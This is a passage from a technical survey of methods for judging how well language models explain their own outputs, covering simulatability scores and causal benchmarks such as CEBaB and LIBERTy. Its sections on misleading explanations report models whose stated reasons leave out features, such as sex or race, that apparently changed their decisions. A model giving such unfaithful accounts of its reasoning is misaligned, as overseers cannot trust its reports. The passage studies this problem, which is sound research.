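The students agreed with each other more than Chen and colleagues' annotators had, probably because they had the easier task of deciding whether a point appeared in a text, not what the model would do. As in the earlier study, similar kappas for people and the model were the reason for using GPT-4 Turbo in a larger evaluation. But on medical advice it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and it had split 13 of the 30 explanations wrongly. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom, although the explanation had given it as a possible cause.

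Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that language models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on skill, such as summarizing, than on those that depend on knowledge. But the instructions for the two tasks were very different. For summaries, the prompt included a warning of a heavy penalty for explanations that were too specific, which encouraged points such as "include the key event". Almost any competent summary does that, so a reader could have predicted it without an explanation. The study has no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

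The low precision for medical advice may be due to misleading explanations, but a model may also have good reason to change its advice. In an example from the paper, a model might tell a user who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to exercise less intensely and warm up properly. If the user adds that they recently started taking a supplement high in caffeine, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. Because the new question contains every detail of the old one, the old suggestions should reappear under this method, and their absence would count as a fault in the explanation even though the model responded sensibly to the new information.

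## Replacing the human reader with a language model

A language model can replace human readers at a fraction of the cost, and GPT-4 agreed with Chen and colleagues' annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But a model can predict correctly for reasons that have little to do with how good the explanation is. Since 2020, researchers have tried several ways to separate these predictions from those the explanation made possible.

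### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can reveal the model's output. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can guess the model's answer from that sentence without knowing how the model decides or even what the question was.

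The researchers call this leakage. They estimate that about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer. They don't consider it a fault, since a good explanation usually points to its conclusion, but it makes raw accuracy nearly useless for comparing explanations. For one of their systems, the reader predicted 99.97% of the outputs correctly.

Their alternative is leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The reader is T5-Base, a small language model trained to predict the other model's outputs. It makes three predictions for each case: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the case goes into the leaking group. Within each group, the gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it, and the score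 is the average of the two gains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 2 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 0.8 points, but the LAS is −4. Weighting the two groups equally stops the leaking explanations from hiding the harm done by the rest, but it also makes half the score depend on ten cases. This is probably why the system with 99.97% accuracy had an LAS of 4.34 with a margin of error of 4.12.

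Three of the researchers also took the reader's role in 600 cases, which required 1,800 responses. The explanation had helped T5 in 159 of these cases, but it helped the researchers in only 50 of those 159. In 104 it made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the output from the input. The correlation between T5's gains and theirs was 0.29, so T5 was a poor substitute for a person in individual cases. Of the measures from the T5 reader, leakage best predicted how crowd workers rated explanations, which is another reason to be careful with such ratings.

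*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) avoids leakage by never showing the reader an explanation of the case it has to predict. The benchmark has yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. The reader, GPT-4, is given ten similar questions with the evaluated model's answers and explanations, and then estimates how likely that model is to answer "yes" to a new question. The questions have no objectively correct answers. If they were about calculus, an explanation that taught the reader calculus would improve its predictions without revealing anything about the evaluated model.

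Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation for two small open models, including free-text explanations and counterfactual inputs (similar questions that the model had answered differently). None reliably lowered GPT-4's average error, where 0 is perfect. The error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other without explanations, and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. GPT-4 could use good explanations, however. For a simple artificial model with known weights, a vague but true description lowered GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16.

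Ten people then worked for 40 hours each on 1,848 of the same prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. Explanations gave them no clear overall benefit either, although free-text explanations helped them on hiring decisions, where they did not help GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every task. A reader that predicts this well may gain less from an explanation, so Mills and colleagues think their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to report a false one. The free-text explanations also came from models with only 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how well current models can explain.

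### Measuring the gain from an explanation

Planting a cue in the prompt tests an explanation only if the model follows the cue, and the strongest models now seldom do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In an online summary, they write that Claude Opus 4 had started to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They quote Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* as saying that the company did not "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for a smaller model of the same generation, describes the reasoning shown to users as having "an uncertain degree of accuracy". Cues still work on weaker models, such as the open ones in Young's study.

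Mayne and colleagues propose a score that needs no cue, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). It takes five steps:

1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a related question.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
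4. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation added.
5. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 8/30, or about 27%. A rise from 90% to 98% is also 8 points, but out of a possible 10, so the NSG is 80%. The score is 0 if explanations make no difference and negative if they make predictions worse.

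NSG measures net improvement, so explanations with an NSG of 27% may still have made some predictions worse. In 100 predictions, they might have corrected 12 of the 30 errors and turned four correct predictions into wrong ones. Leakage of the original answer is not a problem here, because the predictor sees that answer both with and without the explanation.

### Seven thousand pairs of questions

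Six of the seven datasets are tables, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, a person's income, whether a bank customer would sign up for a savings product and whether an employee would leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the models had to choose which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

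In the six tables, both questions in a pair come from existing records that differ in at most two features. This prevents impossible combinations. An earlier method changed one feature at a time and produced cases such as a breast cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. But not all 7,000 pairs come from real records, because the employee data are synthetic and a program generated the traffic dilemmas.

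The researchers tested 18 models from five families with five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the average results for seven of the models. The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
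| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The smallest models scored lowest, but above a modest size, scores showed no clear trend with size. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, with only 4 billion parameters. More reasoning before the answer made little difference for the two models with adjustable reasoning. For the Qwen models, the short explanations that users see helped predictors more than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

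The average covers seven datasets with very different NSGs. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the traffic dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30.4%). NSG was also low in a small test on BBQ, a set of written questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The best results are for short descriptions of table rows with a handful of features, so they don't justify expecting an NSG of 35% for explanations of decisions about ordinary text.

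### When every predictor is wrong

All five predictors made the wrong prediction for 5% to 15% of explanations, which the researchers call "highly misleading". If each predictor had been wrong a fifth of the time and their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong in about 0.03% of cases, so the errors must have a common source.

In one traffic dilemma, a car can either continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, on the grounds that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, after invoking a principle against actively causing harm. Both models' choices killed the men each time,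 and neither model gave sex as a reason.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her job. It changed its prediction when the woman was black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Since both features changed at once, the pair doesn't show which of them mattered. This is a drawback of using natural pairs of records, though such pairs do show how features work together.

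But the count includes every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they had also been wrong before. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading. Others may have described the model's usual behaviour correctly, but each model answered each question only once, and that answer may have been unusual. To estimate the effect of this inconsistency, the researchers had two models answer the questions repeatedly. A predictor that always predicted each model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations scored about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

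On the whole, explanations did not mislead more often where an accurate account of the model's behavior would be embarrassing. In the income data, they misled all the predictors more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, explanations misled 1.83 times as often when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

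### Explanations written by other models

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

In one example, an employee had been with a company for at most two years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet cited her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. The related question described a similar employee with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when given that model's own explanation, but not when given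 the other model's.

On average, the difference was much smaller. For the three largest or strongest models in each family, the results were:

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than another model's in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have "privileged access" to knowledge about themselves. But another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Hong and Roth found much the same when they swapped reasoning between models. An advantage of 3 points in NSG, with a starting accuracy of about 72%, amounts to eight or nine more correct predictions in 1,000.

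Part of the shared benefit may be information about the model, because two models that give the same answer often have similar reasons. The advantage of a model's own explanations doesn't require introspection. A model that tends to weigh an employee's time at the company will do so both when it decides and when it writes an explanation, even if it has no access to how it decided. Later results conflict on the size of the gain and on whether models have such self-knowledge.

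Some of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. They may have assumed that a question would only include a difference between two people if the difference mattered. An explanation that lists several reasons for the original answer makes a change seem less likely, so it would reduce these errors whether or not the reasons are the model's own.

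The choice of predictor also matters. Explanations raised the accuracy of the three open models by 11 to 12 points and that of the two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, by about 5. The difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement, with an NSG of 33% to 36% for the open models and about 23% for the other two. This comparison is only rough, because the table of results by predictor covers about six times as many predictions for the open models as for the other two. The five predictors ranked the 18 models in a fairly similar order, however, so the score is better suited to comparing models than to stating how much an explanation reveals.

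The predictors were all language models. In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy far less than language models'. An NSG of 35% therefore shows that a language model can learn something useful from the explanation, but a doctor or a loan officer might learn less.

### Readers that solve the task themselves

A language model that replaces the human reader can often do the classifier's task itself. If it has to guess how a sentiment classifier labels "The food was hot and the staff were kind", it will probably guess "positive" with or without an explanation.

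*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations based on concepts, which summarize patterns inside a classifier as groups of words, such as "dentistry" and "teeth". In the full version of the test, a language model reads the explanations, sees examples of the classifier's predictions and then predicts its labels for new texts. Testing 24,560 combinations of classifier, explanation and settings cost about $7 with GPT-4o mini. But when the classes had their real names, explanations made no measurable difference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini was ignoring them and classifying the texts itself, so they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations then clearly helped. The explanation methods ranked in much the same order with three different language models as readers, but the researchers had no evidence that the order would be similar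 with human readers.

In September 2026, a partly different team, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, re-examined this method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets of news articles, film reviews, short biographies and texts that express emotions. The explanations they tested were concepts, weights for individual words and free-text reasons. A small language model wrote the free-text reasons for the classifiers' predictions, so these were not self-explanations. The readers were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The experiments took 590 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

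In each test, a reader could see up to 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The researchers chose the new texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A reader that always gives the correct label therefore agrees with the classifier half the time and scores 0.5.

Yet on several datasets, readers scored more than 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and the class names, with no examples and no explanations. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct labels that the reader matches, and $b$ the share of its errors. The score is then

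$$0.5a + 0.5b.$$

The reader can't match more than all of the correct labels, so $a$ is at most 1. For a score of 0.7, this gives

$$0.7 \le 0.5 + 0.5b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \ge 0.4.$$

The reader must have made at least 40% of the classifier's errors too. If it matched only 90% of the correct labels, it must have matched half of the errors. It couldn't have learned these errors from explanations, because it was given none. The same texts are probably hard for both models to classify. For example, both might answer "physician" for a surgeon's biography that mostly describes general patient care.

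The IMDB film reviews show the opposite pattern. Readers given no examples agreed with the correct labels more than 90% of the time but with the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's labels, half of which were wrong.

### Little difference between good and bad explanations

For three of the four readers, concepts raised scores by only one to three percentage points. Word weights produced a significant gain for one reader, and free-text reasons produced none. Llama generally did worse with explanations than without them. Whatever information readers received, they gave the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases.

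Readers didn't necessarily do better with a better explanation. One set of biographies was about dentists, physicians and surgeons. A good method described the dentist class with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while a poor one listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Readers scored 0.712 on average with either explanation.

Telling the readers to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This makes sense if readers rely on their own judgement when a task is easy and look for other information when it isn't.

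Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that the readers ignored the explanations, because the explanations may have contained little useful information. That is particularly likely for the free-text reasons, which were written by a different model from the classifier. But it can't fully explain the results for the concepts, since a reader that used them should have done better with "Dentistry" than with "Scholarship". The readers had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. More capable models might follow explanations more closely, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

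### Hidden names as a second shortcut

Hiding the class names prevents a reader from answering "surgeon" directly, but the reader must then work out what "Class_0" means. An explanation can score well just by helping the reader do this.

The 2026 study demonstrates this with an explanation that deliberately gives only the name of each class and no information about how the classifier decides: Class_0 is associated with "surgeon", Class_1 with "dentist" and so on. This explanation raised scores by only 0.002 when the class names were visible, but by 0.138 when they were hidden, beating the best real method by 0.022. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since a word like "teeth" would still identify the dentists.

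This casts doubt on the ranking in the original ConSim study. The top-ranked methods may have described the classifier well, or they may just have produced words that made the classes easy to recognize. A good explanation will often do both, and the score can't separate the two effects.

### What subtracting a baseline removes

Subtracting a reader's score without explanations from the score with them removes credit for predictions the reader could make anyway. A reader who scores 0.7 both with and without explanations therefore has a gain of zero. This gain is clearly a better measure than accuracy alone.

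If the language model answers without using the explanation, the gain will be near zero whether the explanation is informative or empty. A positive gain is therefore evidence that the explanation contained something useful, but a gain of zero is hard to interpret. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement doesn't help, because the result is still zero.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove the effect of leaked class names, because the reader sees those names only with the explanation. The empty explanation's 0.138 is already a gain over the baseline. To remove the effect, researchers need to compare real explanations with one that reveals only the names, and by that standard the best concept method had a gain of −0.022. The same problem arises when an explanation restates the output. Hase and colleagues also subtracted a baseline, but they still had to sort explanations by leakage.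 When the prediction concerns a different question, a simpler solution is to show the output both with and without the explanation, as NSG does with the original answer.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- include more of the classifier's errors, so that the score depends on how this particular classifier behaves;
- add a baseline that leaks the labels, to check that methods are not winning in this way;
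- use several readers, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a reader can't easily solve from what it already knows.

NSG does fairly well by these standards. It uses five readers, reports their results separately and doesn't hide any names. Its datasets are old and public, and Gemini 3 Pro recognized the diabetes data in four of its explanations. But knowing the correct answers would not have helped the predictors much. On the six datasets with known answers, the models' own average accuracy was between 39% and about 67%, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would often have been wrong about the model. A predictor could still share the model's mistaken assumptions, such as who is likely to leave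 a job. The best available control for this is to use explanations by other models, which reduces the gain specific to a model's own explanation to between 1.7 and 4.3 points of NSG.

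## CEBaB and LIBERTy: benchmarks with measured causal effects

A simulatability score depends partly on how good the reader is at predicting. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much a change to the input changes the model's output and comparing the explanation with that measurement. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind for natural text.

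They had crowd workers rewrite restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unmentioned. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The researchers run a classifier $f$ on both versions, and the difference is the measured effect of service in this review:

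$$\text{effect} = f(x_{\text{edited}}) - f(x_{\text{original}}).$$

The classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible rating, so the effect is a list of differences. An explanation method has to predict that list. Its error is the average distance between predicted and measured effects over all $N$ pairs of reviews:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{dist}(\text{measured}_i, \text{predicted}_i).$$

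CEBaB uses three distances. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two effects, a second distance compares only their size, and Euclidean distance depends on both.

Suppose that a classifier with three labels gives the original review probabilities of 20% negative, 60% neutral and 20% positive, and the edited review 0%, 20% and 80%. The measured effect is (−0.2, −0.4, +0.6). Two explanation methods might predict the following:

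| Predicted effect | Cosine distance | Difference in size | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| (+0.2, +0.4, −0.6) | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |

The first prediction has the right direction but is half the correct size. The second is exactly the right size but implies that a friendlier waiter makes the review more negative.

### What the rewriting cost

The crowd workers edited 2,299 original reviews, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of a text, and five rated the text overall from one to five stars. 254 people took part. *CEBaB*'s supplement lists pay of $0.25 per edit and $0.35 per batch of ten labels or ratings. At those rates, the edits cost about $3,200 and the star ratings about $2,600, not counting the aspect labels or any fees.

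For 99% of the workers' edits, most labellers in the benchmark's own check agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. But this doesn't show that nothing else changed. In one pair from the supplement, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as negative about ambiance and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as not mentioning it. The pair is supposed to isolate the effect of removing a complaint about ambiance, but the edit reverses the whole review, and the typical rating rises from one star to five.

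Different workers also make the same change in different ways. For 176 edits, CEBaB has a second version by another worker with the same goal, and most of these pairs differ by no more than one star in their majority rating. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem, which it is for averages, but the error score compares individual reviews. One star is a large difference there, since changing service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by only 0.98 stars on average. Even a perfect explanation method would therefore have some error, because it has no information about which rewrite the worker chose.

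The measured effects describe the classifier's predictions, which can differ from people's ratings. When service went from negative to positive, a BERT classifier's predictions rose by 1.42 stars, while people's ratings rose by 0.98. An explanation that gave service the same weight as people do would be wrong about this classifier. CEBaB would penalize the explanation for this error, which ratings of plausibility can't do.

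Most of the explanation methods did badly when Abraham and colleagues compared them with a simple baseline. The baseline finds another review that already has the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review as a stand-in. For the BERT classifier, the baseline's error averaged 0.62 over the three distances, compared with 0.87 for random guesses. Only two of the six other methods beat the baseline on any distance, and ConceptSHAP, a relative of SHAP, did worse than random guessing on two of the three.

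### Generating both texts from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editors with a program. The benchmark starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on others and on random noise. The language model GPT-4o then turns the variables' values into a text. To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps all the noise the same, changes one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it and has GPT-4o write a new text from the updated values.

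One of the three datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses. Its equations put age into three groups (0, 1 and 2) and calculate a nurse's years of experience, also in three groups, as

$$\text{experience} = \text{round}(0.8 \times \text{age} + \text{noise}).$$

For example, a nurse in the oldest age group (46 to 55) with a noise term of 0.1 gets a result of 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 20 to 25 years of experience. If the program moves this nurse to the youngest group (24 to 32), the result is 0.1, which rounds to 0, or four to nine years. Seniority depends on both age and experience, so it will often fall too.

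This differs from the definition by Wachter and colleagues, in which everything else stays constant. If a classifier ignored age but reacted strongly to experience, LIBERTy would still measure an effect of age. The explanation "The prediction would have been different had the nurse been younger" would then be true if a younger nurse also has less experience, and false if only the age changes. Both readings are reasonable, but an evaluator has to know which one is meant.

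GPT-4o always picks its most likely next word, so that random differences in wording don't get mixed up with the effect. This alone would make the texts very similar, so each one also has a persona (a few personal details) and a template drawn from a realistic document. Both stay the same in the counterfactual.

| Dataset | What the explained model predicts | Pairs of texts | Source of the templates |
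|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Whether a nurse will experience no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | Questions for a staff interview |
| Disease detection | A disease, from a description of symptoms | 932 | Posts on a Reddit forum about diagnoses |
| CV screening | The quality of a job applicant | 998 | Personal statements |

The texts average more than 300 words, and each causal model has at least eight variables, compared with CEBaB's short reviews and four aspects.

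### Explanation methods on LIBERTy

LIBERTy averages CEBaB's three distances into one error score and adds a second score, order-faithfulness. This idea comes from *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023). If an explanation ranks one change's effect above another's, the first change should also have the larger real effect. Suppose that more education raises an applicant's chance of the top label by 30 points and more work experience raises it by 50. An explanation that estimates these effects at 5 and 10 points has large errors but the right order. The score is the share of such comparisons, over all labels, that the explanation orders correctly, so guessing would get about 0.5.

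Toker and colleagues tested the methods on five models. Three were trained on LIBERTy's texts, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only received instructions. The table gives averages over all five models, and the error for one trained model and one that only received instructions.

| Explanation method | Order-faithfulness | Error, all models | Error, DeBERTa (trained) | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
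| Similar texts, according to a model trained on the same task | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Texts with similar predicted concepts | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Similar texts, according to a general-purpose model | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | Not tested |

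The first three methods work like CEBaB's baseline. To estimate the effect of being younger, they find the three most similar texts about younger nurses and average the model's outputs for them. The best-scoring method leads by much less on GPT-4o than on DeBERTa. This method measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels, so on DeBERTa it is close to explaining a model with a copy of itself.

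Gemini's counterfactuals did poorly on LIBERTy, although Gat and colleagues had found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best explanations on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that such counterfactuals did well on CEBaB because people and language models edit short reviews in much the same way, whereas an edit on LIBERTy must follow the causal model. This is plausible, but the matching methods may also have an advantage on LIBERTy because they choose among texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same equations and templates as the test texts, while Gemini writes its own edits.

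One of LIBERTy's experiments also fits the causal argument badly. It compared four prompts for Gemini on the CV data, and LIBERTy says the best one held a concept's causes fixed and let its consequences change. In the published figures, that prompt had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. A prompt that held every other concept fixed did better, with an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58, even though the correct counterfactuals include changes to the consequences. That prompt would still have done worse than matching.

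### What the human ratings are needed for

Thirteen graduates checked a sample of LIBERTy's texts, producing 2,057 labels. On five-point scales, the texts averaged 4.79 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency. Pairs of texts averaged 4.44 for how believable it was that the same person could have written both if one fact had been different. The graduates also found 94.2% of the concept values that GPT-4o was supposed to express in the texts.

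The paper reports an average agreement between judges of 0.91, but it is unclear what this figure measures. A note to the results says it covers only the yes-or-no question of whether a concept is present. But the judges found 100% of the concepts in the disease texts, so they should have agreed completely on that question, and the reported agreement is only 0.92. The figure must therefore measure something else, perhaps whether a text states a concept or merely implies it. On the five-point scales, two judges differed by half a point on average.

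Toker and colleagues say that human validation "is not required" for the evaluation to be faithful, and that it only shows that the texts are realistic. They are right about coherence and fluency, because the measured effect comes from running the model on two texts and would be just as exact if both were clumsy. The raters also never saw an explanation or a prediction, so their scores can't show whether LIBERTy ranks explanation methods correctly.

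When raters checked the CV texts for concepts, they found only 84.7% of the intended values. If the program raises an applicant's work experience and GPT-4o leaves it out, any change in the prediction must come from other differences between the texts. LIBERTy will still count that change as the effect of work experience, and give a lower score to a method that describes the model being explained correctly. Toker and colleagues could reply that GPT-4o is part of their causal model, so the effect is by definition whatever follows from changing the variable. That definition is consistent, but a user who reads "work experience" in an explanation will take it to mean experience that the applicant mentioned. An evaluation of the effect in that sense needs someone to check the texts.

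### Testing the faithfulness scores themselves

CEBaB and LIBERTy test methods that explain a model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies the same idea to the scores that researchers use to decide whether an explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava edited the facts stored in a model to get explanations that they knew to be faithful or unfaithful.

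One version of a model is edited to represent Rihanna as a researcher, and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A faithfulness score should be higher for the faithful explanation, and diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it is.

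The four tasks are checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type, and answering multi-step questions from StrategyQA. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote most of the explanations with templates or GPT-4o. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5 7B and then Gemma 2 9B.

| Faithfulness score | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
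|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| Insert random words, check for a mention | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| *Reasoning before the answer* | | | | |
| Cut off a third of the reasoning | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
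| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Add a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. Tests that damage the reasoning are based on the assumption that a model that relies on its reasoning will then change its answer, while paraphrasing the reasoning should not change it.

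Zaman and Srivastava compare all these figures with 0.5, the result of guessing. Paraphrasing was the most reliable by this standard, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of eight cases. No score was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions.

The insertion test's zeros come from ties, which count as failures, rather than from a preference for unfaithful explanations. The test gives each explanation a pass or a fail. Both explanations in a pair are written before the researchers insert a random adjective, so neither is likely to contain it, and both will pass or fail together. If ties counted as half, the test would score 0.5. Counting ties as failures also exaggerates the advantage of graded scores over pass-or-fail ones. On Qwen's facts, replacing the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.008 when the researchers recorded only whether the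 answer changed, and 0.824 when they recorded how far its probability moved.

The results for analogies are also doubtful, because the edits may not have worked. An edited model should predict the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. Edited models nearly always did so for facts, but less than half the time for analogies. CC-SHAP could therefore have scored 0.94 by agreeing with incorrect faithfulness labels.

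The results for facts are more trustworthy but still poor. The dots test picked the faithful explanation in 82% of pairs for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, so a researcher relying on it would have drawn opposite conclusions about the two models. Results did not improve steadily with model size. On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paraphrase test scored 0.94 for counting but 0.40 for analogies. Sun points out that this kind of ground truth holds only for the tasks and edits that produced it.

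### Turning a sentence into a concept and an amount

CEBaB and LIBERTy can't score a written explanation directly, because they require a number for each concept on a fixed list. Toker and colleagues say that free-text explanations lie outside their scope. Someone first has to convert the explanation into these numbers, and four explanations of the negative label for "The food was cold but the staff were kind" show what that involves.

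| Explanation | Concept | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| It would have been positive had the food been hot. | Food | Enough to change the label |
| The cold food weighed heavily. | Food | "Heavily" |
| The food mattered more than the staff. | Food and service | Food has the larger effect |
| The word "but" made the review sound negative. | Not on CEBaB's list | None given |

The amount is the hardest part. Suppose one judge takes "heavily" to mean 60 percentage points and another takes it to mean 30. In the earlier example, changing "cold" to "hot" and "but" to "and" raised the probability of a positive label by 65 points, so the first judge's reading would be off by 5 points and the second's by 35. If the crowd worker had changed only "cold" to "hot", the effect would have been 25 points, and the errors would be 35 and 5. The same explanation can therefore score well or badly depending on how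 the judge reads "heavily" and which words the crowd worker changes.

Order-faithfulness carries over better because the third explanation can be scored without any amounts. But it works only for explanations that compare concepts, and many don't.

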